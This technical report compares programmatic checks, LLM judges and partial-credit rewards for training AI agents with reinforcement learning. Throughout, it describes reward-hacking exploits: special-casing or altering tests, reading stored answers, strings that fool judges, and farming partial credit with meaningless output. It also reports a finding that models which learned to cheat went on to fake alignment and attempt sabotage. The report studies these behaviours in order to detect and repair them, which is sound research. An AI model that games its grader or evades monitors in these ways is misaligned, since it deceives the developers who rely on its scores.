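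How varied the training is may affect gaming more than whether a program or a judge does the scoring. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) uses a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common in training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model.

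Suppose, to simplify, that a developer trains an agent on 100,000 attempts. If all of them are in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn rewards in every attempt. If they are split evenly across 1,000 environments, that trick can earn rewards in only 100 attempts, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can still earn them in every environment. Generating thousands of checkable environments and using a judge to train on any task both add variety, so if the prediction is right, both risk teaching agents this habit.

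### Noticing and repairing

The exploits differ in what gives them away and in what a developer can do about them:

| Exploit | How a developer could notice it | How to repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the tests | The program fails on new inputs | Use fresh or varied hidden tests |
| Altering the grader | The files have changed, or a clean copy of the grader gives another score | Keep the grader out of the agent's reach |
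| Reading stored answers | The log shows the search, or scores fall without access | Remove the answers or block access |
| Odd strings and formatting that fool a judge | They look odd to a reader | Add a rule that rejects them |
| Favoured words, tone or self-praise | They become more common during training | Change the criteria or the judge |
| Invented policies and requirements | A person reads the answers | No reliable repair yet |

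Exploits of programs leave evidence that another program can usually test. EleutherAI's secure checkers measured cheating automatically, although they also flagged honest bugs. Answers that game a judge may look normal when read one at a time. In CHERRL, monitors that read responses step by step missed three of the six cases of hacking, and giving them the scores didn't help. A tool-using agent that compared early and late responses found all six. It placed the start of the hacking within 16 steps of the reference in five cases and 82 steps late in the sixth. General coding agents also detected every case but were less accurate about when the hacking began.

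A second judge won't reliably detect gaming if it shares the first one's weakness. The training judge, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 all rated the answers from Liu and colleagues' Llama model as excellent. Anyone who read a few of those answers would have seen the problem at once. A developer who trains on a judge's scores therefore needs people to read some of the results, including those that every judge rates highly.

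Rewriting a judge's instructions can also fail to fix it. Liu and colleagues designed their original prompt to resist manipulation. They then changed its wording and structure and added rules aimed at the Llama model's exact strategy, but the judge, gpt-oss-120b, still didn't detect the strategy.

Adding a fixed rule to a judge stops the pattern the rule targets, but the model can still exploit others. Lyu and colleagues tested this in four runs. In two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the model had never relied on it and exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the model had exploited. This delayed hacking by only 10 and 20 steps, and the model then exploited something else. A developer who fixes weaknesses one by one should therefore recalculate exposure after each fix.

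Repairing a program is more dependable, but it can have side effects if it makes the real task harder. Prime Intellect added a rule against using the letter "v", so the model had to break a rule to earn the bonus for writing "silver". It adopted the word even more readily, because the new rule also limited how much it could improve at the task. Warnings in the prompt didn't help either. When told not to write about metals, a 1-billion-parameter model began to use "silver" regularly after 41 steps, compared with 64 without the warning. A 3-billion-parameter model did so after 53 steps with the warning and 66 without it. Naming the topic may have made the word more likely.

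Developers can also leave the scorer alone and change the training. Ackermann and colleagues subtract a penalty from the objective:

$$\max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}[R] - \gamma \, \lVert \nabla_\phi J \rVert^2$$

$R$ is the reward and $J$ is its average for a model with parameters $\phi$. The second term penalises steep regions, where a small change in the model makes a large difference to the reward. The idea is that a trick such as adding brackets often depends on exact details, so it produces a narrow peak, whereas real skill produces a broad one. In the GSM8K runs, they compared it with a more common remedy, a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty for drift raised accuracy with the judge, though by less, and lowered it with the rule:

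| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 20.7% | 72.9% | 1.9% |
| Penalty for drift | 44.2% | 24.2% | 72.4% | 55.5% |
| Penalty for steepness | 56.2% | 41.0% | 75.7% | 67.8% |

The penalty for steepness repaired most of the damage in the larger model, but both models still learned less well from the judge than from the rule. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could make things worse if a judge's error covers a broad region. A general bias toward confident answers might be such an error. Liu and colleagues also tried a penalty for drift, but their models still hacked the judges.

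### From one task to the next

A developer may use one judge for thousands of tasks, so a phrase that earns undeserved reward on one may work on all of them. The Llama model's strategy carried over to different requests and a different judge. Loopholes in programs tend to be more local. If the check for Ana's refund omits the lamp order, exploiting that gap doesn't help an agent cheat on a spreadsheet task. The exception is a flaw in software that many tasks share, such as a test runner the agent can modify or a folder of answers it can open.

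Models that learn some exploits can start looking for others, even if each exploit is specific to one kind of task. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked them to cheat, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were about equally able to, each finding about 35% of the new exploits. But only GPT-OSS had become much more inclined to cheat without being asked, using about 25% of the new exploits, compared with fewer than 5% for Qwen.

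Anthropic found a wider effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Its researchers taught a model about some ways to cheat and trained it in coding environments from Anthropic's production training. Once the model learned to cheat there, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' goals and attempt sabotage while working as a coding agent, although nobody had rewarded it for doing these things. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misconduct persisted in agent tasks.

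One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable there. It still cheated, but the other misconduct no longer followed, presumably because it had not learned to treat cheating as a betrayal. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a prompt that asks the model to exploit every flaw it can and explains that this helps developers test their environments. The same paper reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents does not prevent the other misconduct. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that after common remedies, a model can behave well in most tests but still misbehave when a particular context returns.

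The production environments in Anthropic's study involved code, so its result is evidence about gaming programs. There is less evidence on whether learning to flatter a judge has the same effect. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) found some misaligned behaviour in models that had learned to imitate harmless cheats on writing and coding tasks, but those models copied the cheats from examples rather than discovering them through reinforcement learning. Until someone trains a model to exploit a judge and then gives it Anthropic's tests for sabotage, a developer can't assume that a judge's loopholes are less dangerous than a program's just because they involve only words.

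## Pass or fail against partial credit

Prime Intellect's experiments suggest that an agent exploits loopholes soonest when it can't make progress on the real task. Rewarding partial success is one way to let it make progress. If an agent cancels Ana's kettle order but forgets the refund, it could earn half the reward under partial credit, where pass or fail would give it none.

Developers choose between pass-or-fail rewards and partial credit whether they use judges or programs. A judge readily gives graded scores, but a developer can ask it for a yes or no instead. A program can require every condition to hold, or it can count the conditions that do. For example, each of OpenComputer's desktop tasks has several checks, so a program can report the share that an agent passed.

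### When every attempt fails

With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learns from a group only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of this in a group of $n$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 48% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 25% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 98% | 15% | 48% |

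On a task with a 2% success rate, every attempt fails in about 85% of groups of eight attempts, so the agent learns nothing from those groups under a pass-or-fail reward. Partial credit lets it learn from many of them, because failed attempts can still pass different numbers of tests.

But those differences may mean very little, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them, as it does small differences between a judge's scores. Suppose a task has 50 tests, and four attempts pass 35, 35, 35 and 36 of them. Their rewards are 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72, with a mean of 0.705 and a standard deviation of about 0.0087. The last attempt gets an advantage of 0.015 / 0.0087, or +1.73, the same as a single success among four attempts graded pass or fail. The others get −0.58. GRPO reinforces the last attempt equally strongly whether it passed the extra test through real progress or a lucky default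 value.

Not dividing by the standard deviation helps, because the attempt with the extra test then gets 0.015, while a lone complete success gets 0.75.

### More attempts instead of partial credit

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that a pass-or-fail reward can be enough even for long tasks. They blame earlier disappointing results on groups of attempts that were too small to contain a success on hard tasks, and on repeated training on a small set of tasks, which narrowed the agent's behaviour until it stopped exploring.

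They tested this on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated applications and hidden tests check the final state. They trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks, with 32 attempts per task at each step. They kept the hardest tasks, which some earlier researchers had dropped as harmful. To limit drift, they used each batch of attempts for only one update, penalised departures from the original model, and gave every token the agent produced equal weight, so long attempts counted fully.

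The untrained model completed 22.8% of the 168 ordinary test tasks. Pu and colleagues then trained the model several times, changing one part of the method each time:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method, pass-or-fail reward | 79.5% |
| Share of tests passed as the reward | 77.7% |
| Long attempts given less weight per token | 74.1% |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% |
| No penalty for drift | 72.5% |
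| Groups of 8 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch | 62.1% |

Pu and colleagues call the 1.8-point difference between the two rewards only suggestive, because they trained each version once. The result is decent evidence that partial credit was unnecessary here, but weak evidence that it did harm. They also compared the rewards only in groups of 32 attempts, where partial credit should matter least. A run with partial credit in groups of eight would show whether it can make up for the smaller group.

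The result for groups of eight has another problem, which they acknowledge. That run used a quarter as many attempts in total. At a 2% success rate, 1,000 attempts contain about 20 successes whether the groups have 8 attempts or 80, and almost all of those successes share a group with failures. Much of the benefit of larger groups may therefore come from making more attempts. The full run made 259,200 attempts and took about 2,690 GPU-hours.

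Larger groups don't always help this much. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports success rates of 41.5%, 43.0% and 43.3% for groups of 4, 6 and 16. If the agent succeeded on about 40% of attempts at a typical training task, 84% of groups of four would contain both a success and a failure, so larger groups could add little.

The reliability of the environment may matter more than the form of the reward. Similar training runs stopped improving at about 47% before Pu and colleagues stabilised their server, and comparable methods reached 73% to 74% afterwards. Pu and colleagues left out attempts that the server had spoiled, as Paniego did with rendering timeouts.

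They applied the same principles to software repair and raised another model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%. Although they defend pass-or-fail rewards, they distinguished between failures in this work, giving a wrong fix 0 but deducting 0.2 if the agent crashed or produced no usable fix.

### T1 and the number of tests passed

Tencent's Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, chose partial credit for an agent that works in a Linux terminal. On many of their training tasks, complete successes were too rare to teach the model much. They used PPO, with one attempt per task at each step, and set the reward to

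$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

where $P$ is the number of *assertions*, or individual conditions in the task's checker, that the attempt satisfied.

The Tencent team counts assertions because the same share can represent different amounts of work. An agent that satisfies 10 of 20 and one that satisfies 2 of 4 both satisfy half, but the first has probably done more. The formula gives them 0.5 and 0.1. This assumes that each assertion represents a similar amount of work, which the team aimed for but doesn't guarantee.

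Because the scale is fixed, a complete solution to the median task, which has four assertions, earns 0.2, less than a half-finished solution to a task with 20 assertions. This wouldn't matter in GRPO, because rescaling a whole group's rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. In PPO, however, tasks with more assertions can have more influence on training.

The model improved from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks. But the Tencent team's runs differ in much more than the reward:

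| Reward | Training tasks | Score before | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 14,601 from a public collection | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Assertions satisfied | 37,484 generated, unfiltered | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Assertions satisfied | 15,000 generated, filtered | 49.4% | 64.0% |

The pass-or-fail run started with a weaker model and an untrained critic (the network that predicts rewards in PPO), and it used different tasks. It also lacked a technique that keeps the model's internal routing the same during training as during the attempts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't isolated the effect of the reward.

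They also tried GRPO on the filtered tasks with the same assertion-based reward. It scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the PPO run reached 56.2% after 10, so the choice of algorithm seems to matter too. The 64.0% may also be slightly inflated, because it is the best score among 11 checkpoints that the team measured on the same benchmark.

The AppWorld and T1 results are less contradictory than they first appear. Pu and colleagues' model could already complete nearly a quarter of AppWorld's test tasks, and within about ten steps of training, every group of attempts included at least one success. Tencent's model could hardly ever finish many of its tasks, so partial credit could help it more.

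### A high score for the wrong approach

The most controlled comparison comes from Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models to write single programs, changing only whether the reward was the share of tests passed or 1 for passing them all. Each problem got 16 attempts per step. They measured how often one attempt was fully correct, and how often at least one of 16 was:

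| Model and algorithm | One attempt: pass or fail | One attempt: share | 16 attempts: pass or fail | 16 attempts: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

RLOO is similar to GRPO but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With GRPO, partial credit made the first model learn faster early on, but the benefit had almost disappeared by the end. In all four comparisons, the models trained with partial credit were less likely to find at least one correct solution in 16 attempts.

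Partial credit provided many more distinctions than pass or fail. Of the groups with any difference in reward, 77.5% had at least three different rewards. But passing more tests often didn't mean a program was closer to being correct.

One problem asks for a grid in which each number is the product of all the other numbers in the original grid. A program that multiplied everything together and then divided passed 84% of the tests before the huge numbers made it too slow. Another program used a better method but failed every test because of a small mistake. Training with the share of tests passed as the reward reinforced the first program and discouraged the second.

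Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare failed attempts at 392 problems with correct solutions. In 57.4% of the problems, training reinforced an attempt with an unhelpful approach while discouraging one that was nearly right. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on DeepSeek-R1's labels, but a separate measurement that didn't use them showed the same problem. When no attempt in a group was fully correct, an update based on partial credit barely changed the probability of a correct solution.

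Partial credit may suit an agent's task better than it suits a single program. Cancelling an order and issuing a refund, for example, are separate pieces of work, and an agent that has done one correctly has probably learned something it can reuse. A program with the wrong algorithm, by contrast, usually needs rewriting.

### Farming partial credit

Equal credit for every condition would work badly even for Ana's refund. If each of the earlier check's three conditions is worth a third, an agent that does nothing earns 0.33, because the lamp order hasn't changed. An agent that forgets the refund earns 0.67, and so does one that refunds the kettle correctly but also cancels the lamp.

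A developer can avoid this by making cancellation of the lamp order a veto, like the blockers in FrontierCode, and splitting the credit between the two changes Ana asked for. Doing nothing then earns 0, forgetting the refund earns 0.5 and cancelling the lamp earns 0. Like any other check, a partial-credit check should give no reward for the untouched starting state.

An agent can learn to pursue even a small reward for incomplete work instead of solving the task. *Agnostics* (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to solve programming problems in the language Lua. A correct program earned 1, and one that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer earned 0.2. The models learned to call their answer a "draft" and submit programs that ignored the problem, for instance by printing "0". They scored lower than a comparison model trained without the partial reward.

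A short calculation shows why this can pay. Suppose an honest attempt is correct with probability $q$ and crashes with probability $c$. Otherwise, it runs but gives a wrong answer. Its average reward is

$$q + 0.2(1-q-c)$$

while printing "0" reliably earns 0.2. The honest attempt earns more only if $q > c/4$. If 40% of honest attempts crash, more than 10% must be correct. So the incentive to give up is strongest on hard problems, which are the ones that partial credit is supposed to help with.

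More generous partial credit makes this worse. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything, with the remaining 0.4 for passing tests. If unsuccessful programs pass no tests, an honest attempt earns more than a meaningless printout only if $q > c$. In the same example, more than 40% of honest attempts would have to be correct.

Agents can also exploit partial credit by working longer. When Tencent trained smaller, 27-billion-parameter models, the number of turns per attempt grew out of control as the agents tried to pass more tests. In the main T1 run, the average number of turns doubled from about 10 to 21 and then levelled off. In one evaluation, the finished model averaged 94.4 turns per task, up from 31.5 before reinforcement learning. Much of that extra work was probably useful, because the model solved more tasks, but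 its success rate on the hardest group of tasks rose only from 30% to 33%.

### Credit for checking one's own work

Partial credit can also reward how an agent works. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) use a judge to score whether a coding agent tested its own fix properly. They point out that a pass-or-fail reward gives a lucky fix the same score as one the agent carefully checked.

The judge reads the whole attempt and gives seven scores from 0 to 1. The fix itself counts for 15% of the total, and six scores for the agent's own testing make up the other 85%. The most heavily weighted score is for whether the agent's tests reproduce the reported bug. To assess this, the judge can see the official tests and a known fix, but it is instructed not to penalise a different fix or an agent that didn't run the hidden tests. Errors during the work lower the scores only if the agent ignores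 or misreports them.

Peng and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and tested it on SWE-bench Verified:

| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 61.4% |
| Pass-or-fail reward with balanced groups | 69.1% |
| With the judged process score | 69.7% |

Each balanced group was meant to contain eight attempts, three to five of them successful, selected from up to 16 attempts at the same problem. This deals with sparse rewards without giving partial credit, and it produced almost the same improvement without the judged process score, which added 0.6 points, or three problems out of 500. That difference is too small to show that the score helped, particularly because the figures compare whole training recipes.

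The process score rose to 0.76 during training, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that the agent was checking its work better. But the judge that gave this score also supplied the reward, so part of the increase could come from the agent writing tests that score well without checking its work any better. The rising success rate is reassuring because it was measured with hidden tests. A better check on the process score would be to have people examine the agent's tests, or to count how many deliberately broken fixes those tests catch.

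### Making partial credit safer

*Milestones* reward stages of the work instead of individual tests. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang and colleagues give credit for steps such as loading the data, building a model and training it. A failed program starts at −10 and earns 0.1 for each milestone, so five milestones raise its reward only to −9.5. A separate copy of the language model inserts the messages that mark each milestone. If the agent inserted them itself, it could learn to print "loaded data" without loading anything.

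Other developers change how much each test counts. If a task has 18 easy tests and two hard ones, an agent can earn 90% of the reward without solving the difficult part. *Beyond Binary* (2026) allows tests to have different weights. *RefineRL* (2026) counts the tests that a program passes before its first failure and squares their share of the total. Passing the first five of ten tests then earns 0.25 instead of 0.5, and passing the first nine earns 0.81. Unlike an ordinary count, this reward depends on the order of the tests.

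A *full-success bonus* leaves a large gap between almost finishing and finishing. Tencent kept one such formula for comparison:

$$r = \max\left(b,\; 0.4\,\frac{P}{T}\right)$$

Here $b$ is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise, and $T$ is the number of assertions in the task. An incomplete attempt can earn at most 0.4.

Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, one passes all ten tests, one passes the first nine and six pass only the first five. GRPO would give them these advantages:

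| Reward | Complete success | Nine tests | Five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Share of tests | +1.97 | +1.46 | −0.57 |
| Share squared | +2.04 | +1.38 | −0.57 |
| Full-success bonus | +2.59 | +0.15 | −0.46 |

Squaring changes little in this case, but the bonus nearly removes the reward for the near miss. If no attempt succeeded completely and the other seven all passed five tests, the near miss would get +2.65 under every rule except pass or fail. The bonus therefore protects against rewarding a wrong approach only when the agent sometimes finds the right one.

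A *curriculum* changes what the agent practises or how its reward works over time. Li and colleagues rewarded the share of tests passed for the first third of training and only complete success after that. The final success rate was 40.6%, the same as with a pass-or-fail reward throughout. Weighting the tests by difficulty gave 40.4%.

Choosing tasks by difficulty has a clearer effect on the amount of useful feedback. Replacing tasks that the agent solves 2% of the time with tasks it solves 25% of the time raises the share of useful groups of eight attempts from 15% to 90%, with no change to the reward. For Orchard's reinforcement learning, Peng and colleagues selected tasks that an initial model had solved at least once in eight attempts but no more than half the time. The agent then never practises the hardest tasks, which turned out to be valuable in AppWorld, but a developer can bring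 them back as the agent improves.

Developers can also use partial success without making it a reward. Peng and colleagues had a model estimate, at each step of a failed attempt, how likely the agent was to succeed. They then trained the agent to imitate only the stretches where that estimate rose. The agent's success rate rose from 59.3% to 61.2% before any reinforcement learning. The agent that reached 61.2% also had about twice as many training examples, so the extra data may explain some of the gain.

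### Choosing a reward for a task

A developer can start by measuring how often the untrained agent succeeds. To give a group a chance $\tau$ of containing a success, it needs roughly

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

attempts. At a success rate of 5%, an 80% chance takes 32 attempts. At 2%, it takes 80. If the developer can afford this, pass or fail is the better choice for most tasks with a reliable check. It is also the better choice when an incomplete result is useless or dangerous, such as a payment that leaves one account but never reaches the other.

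Partial credit is more useful when complete success is too rare to appear in a group of attempts of any practical size, provided that parts of the task are valuable on their own. For example, an agent that extracts four facts from a press release and gets three right has done most of a useful job. The developer should give no credit for conditions that were true at the start, and should withdraw all credit if the agent causes serious damage. Adding a bonus for full success is sensible once the agent begins to complete the task in some attempts.

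A judged process score makes most sense when many attempts already pass and the developer wants to favour the careful ones. The developer can then gate the score on passing the check, so that an agent can't earn it by thoroughly testing a wrong answer. For tasks without a programmatic check, such as writing memos, partial credit from a rubric may be the only practical option, but small differences in rubric scores should carry little weight in training.

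Partial credit is also safer for measuring an agent than for training it, because an agent can't adapt to the score while it is only being measured. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* compares two agents by the tests they passed, since neither completed a DeepSWE task.

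## Agents trained both ways and compared

The most direct way to compare a program with a judge is to train the same agent with each. The comparison is fair only if the starting model, the tasks, the training algorithm and the number of attempts stay the same. The rewards must also take the same form. If the program gives only 0 or 1 and the judge gives partial credit, the judge's agent may do better just because of the partial credit. The final test of both agents should rely on neither the program nor the judge, and repeated runs should show how much the scores vary by chance.

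Most of the experiments below break at least one of these conditions, so their set-ups matter as much as their scores.

### Four rewards for software repair

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B to fix bugs and add features in five open-source projects. They used GRPO with 90 training tasks and groups of four attempts, and tested each agent on 25 other tasks:

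| Reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 4.0% |
| 1 if all the project's tests pass, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Share of the project's tests passed | 22.0% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B, a small reward model for code | 7.2% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |

The two models that Wang and Ammanabrolu call "judges" wrote test suites, and those tests scored the agent's work. The models didn't score the work by reading it, so in this report's terms the experiment compares existing checks with generated ones. The better generated checks produced less than a third of the improvement that the real tests did, and Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that developers should rely on real tests instead.

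The real tests also gave the worst result of the four when the agent was rewarded only for passing all of them, probably because the groups were small. The scores above are average shares of tests passed, so the untrained model can't have completed more than 4% of the test tasks. If the training tasks were equally hard, at most 15% of the untrained model's groups of four attempts contained a success, and the pass-or-fail agent learned nothing from the other groups. Pu and colleagues successfully used pass-or-fail rewards on AppWorld, with groups of 32 and tasks that the model could already sometimes complete.

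Scoring the agents by the share of tests passed also favours the one trained on that measure. Its 22% could include many half-working repairs and few complete ones. With 25 test tasks, the lead of the agent trained on the real tests over the one trained on GPT-4.1's is equivalent to only about three complete solutions.

Other settings could have hidden the differences altogether. When the agent could make only 10 tool calls per attempt, training left its score at 3%. With 25 calls it reached 18%, and with 40 it reached 22%. A comparison of two rewards under one algorithm also may not hold under another. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a text adventure game, where it started at 29% success. With PPO, a reward about every third step produced no improvement, while a reward only at the end raised success to 41%. With RLOO, the frequent rewards did better, reaching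 55% compared with 35% for the single reward.

### A judge, a program, or a judge with the program's evidence

Wang and colleagues compared programmatic checks and language-model judges more directly, using the generated applications of Agent World Model. GPT-5 wrote a check for each task. One group of agents trained only on the check's verdict, which was 1 or 0. A second group trained on the verdict of a judge that was given only the trajectory. For a third group, the judge, GPT-5, was also given the check's report on what had changed in the database.

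| Model | Reward | BFCLv3 | τ²-bench, one attempt | τ²-bench, any of four attempts | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 54.92 | 15.83 | 34.89 | 6.15 |
| | Judge | 51.92 | 15.65 | 35.97 | 6.70 |
| | Code | 55.66 | 14.93 | 32.01 | 6.15 |
| | Judge with code's evidence | 64.50 | 22.57 | 43.89 | 6.70 |
| 8B | Untrained | 53.83 | 26.44 | 50.72 | 6.70 |
| | Judge | 55.46 | 26.44 | 52.52 | 10.62 |
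| | Code | 60.00 | 29.59 | 52.88 | 5.59 |
| | Judge with code's evidence | 65.94 | 33.45 | 55.40 | 11.17 |
| 14B | Untrained | 61.25 | 36.69 | 55.40 | 8.38 |
| | Judge | 65.44 | 31.03 | 55.76 | 10.62 |
| | Code | 65.04 | 29.50 | 53.60 | 8.38 |
| | Judge with code's evidence | 70.18 | 39.03 | 57.19 | 12.29 |

The judge with the code's evidence had the best score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and tied for best in the other. The judge alone beat the code alone in eight of the 12, including all four at 14B, although Wang and colleagues describe it as the weakest option. Some of these differences are tiny. The MCP-Universe scores are consistent with 179 tasks, so the 4B agents differ by a single task on that benchmark. The 14B model also trained for only 32 steps, compared with up to 96 for the smaller ones.

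In eight of the 24 results from training with the judge alone or the code alone, the agent did worse than the untrained model. The largest drop was on τ²-bench with the 14B model, which succeeded on 36.7% of single attempts before training, 31.0% after training with the judge alone and 29.5% after training with the code alone.

The evidence from the database is an obvious reason for the combination's success, but partial credit may be another. The combined reward gave 0.1 for partial completion, which the code alone could not. (Wang and colleagues don't specify whether the judge alone could.) Because GRPO magnifies small differences, a lone 0.1 in a group of zeros counts as much as a lone complete success, so the agent could learn from groups in which every attempt failed. Training with the code's reward plus partial credit, or with the combined reward minus partial credit, would separate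 the two explanations.

### How repeatable and expensive the judge was

Wang and colleagues also tested how often a judge repeats its own verdict. They took 100 attempts from the 8B agent's training and had three models each judge every attempt five times, using the evidence from the code. The table covers verdicts on whether the agent completed the task. Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to more than two verdicts.

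| Judge | Same verdict all five times | Agreement between two readings | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 95.5% | 0.891 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.0% | 91.8% | 0.826 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 76.3% | 88.1% | 0.728 |

Even with GPT-5.1, a typical group of 16 would contain one or two attempts whose verdict might change if the judge read them again. When the judge also had to recognise partial completion and faults in the environment, as it did in training, GPT-5.1 was fully consistent on only 82.7% of attempts. The judge used in training was GPT-5, which this test didn't include. These figures don't measure accuracy, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

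Judging cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts, or less than a fifth of a cent per attempt. Judging a run of 96 training steps would cost around $173. Cost is therefore a weak reason to avoid using a judge for tasks of this size, which took a strong model 8.5 steps on average.

### Adding a trained judge to the tests

Instead of asking a general model for a verdict, a developer can train a judge for one kind of work. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained one to read a coding agent's full attempt and answer YES or NO to whether it resolved the issue. The judge has 30 billion parameters and learned from about 100,000 attempts. Its score is the probability of YES relative to NO:

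$$s = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

where each $\ell$ is the log-probability that the judge assigns to that answer. Shum and colleagues then added the score to the result of the tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the tests show the issue resolved} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent didn't finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a resolved attempt earns between 1 and 2, a finished failure between 0 and 1, and an unfinished attempt between −0.5 and 0.5. A failed attempt therefore can't outscore a resolved one, and can tie only if the judge scores the failure 1 and the success 0. For finished attempts, the reward is twice the additive reward from the invoice example, so the judge's score can still reinforce a persuasive failure when every attempt fails.

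They trained a coding agent, also with 30 billion parameters, using 16 attempts per task and a relative of GRPO called GSPO. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on tests alone solved 51.8% of the problems, and the agent trained on the sum solved 54.8%. Four other benchmarks gave these percentages:

| Benchmark | Tests alone | Judge alone | Tests plus judge | Poorly trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
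| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0 | 20.4 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3 | 33.0 | 35.7 | 21.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Terminal-Bench | 30.0 | 31.3 | 32.5 | 15.0 |

A three-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is 15 problems out of 500 and could be partly luck, but the combination led on all five benchmarks, which makes luck less likely. Part of the gain may again come from the form of the reward, because the tests gave only 0 or 1, while the judge's score could distinguish between two failures or two successes. Training with the judge alone produced faster progress at first but a weaker final result, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in the judge's scores.

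The tests and the judge nearly tied, but the labels in the judge's training data came from tests. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to predict test results well enough to replace the tests when training an agent, but it does not show that a judge can do without tests altogether. Shum and colleagues removed tasks that no attempt had solved, since those often had unfair tests. They argue that a large and varied collection lets the judge learn a cleaner idea of correctness than any one test suite contains, which is plausible if the errors in the tests are scattered.

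### Why a good selector can be a bad trainer

Developers often evaluate a judge by having it choose the best of several attempts. Shum and colleagues found that this can be badly misleading. When two early versions of their judge chose among an agent's attempts, they improved its success rate by 4.7% and 4.5% respectively. When used as rewards for reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement and the second made training collapse.

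Choosing the best attempt depends only on which score is highest. Training uses all the scores. Suppose two judges score the same four attempts (the numbers are invented):

| Attempt | First judge's score | Advantage | Second judge's score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | +1.12 | 0.9 | +0.93 |
| Success | 0.8 | +0.82 | 0.2 | −1.67 |
| Failure | 0.3 | −0.67 | 0.8 | +0.56 |
| Failure | 0.1 | −1.27 | 0.7 | +0.19 |

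Both judges choose a successful attempt, but an agent trained with the second judge learns to repeat both failures and avoid one of the successes.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or *AUC*, detects this. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. The table has four success-failure pairs. The first judge ranks all four correctly, for an AUC of 1, and the second ranks two correctly, for an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

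*Expected calibration error* measures whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. A judge is well calibrated if about 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are successes. To calculate the error, Shum and colleagues sort $n$ attempts into ten bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its actual success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n} \left| \text{success rate}_m - \text{average score}_m \right|$$

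where $n_m$ is the number of attempts in bin $m$. If 60 of 100 attempts score 0.9 but only 60% of those succeed, and the other 40 score 0.2 and 20% of those succeed, the error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18.

The judge that worked well as a reward had an AUC 0.095 higher than the other's and about a third of its calibration error. Each judge was trained on 20,000 attempts, but the mixtures differed. The better judge's training data had two successes for every failure and came from several agents working on several task collections. The other's had one success for every four failures and came from a single outside model working on one collection. Changing the mixture can affect calibration far more than ranking. In a separate test, moving from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures raised the calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349 but lowered AUC only from 0.805 to 0.778.

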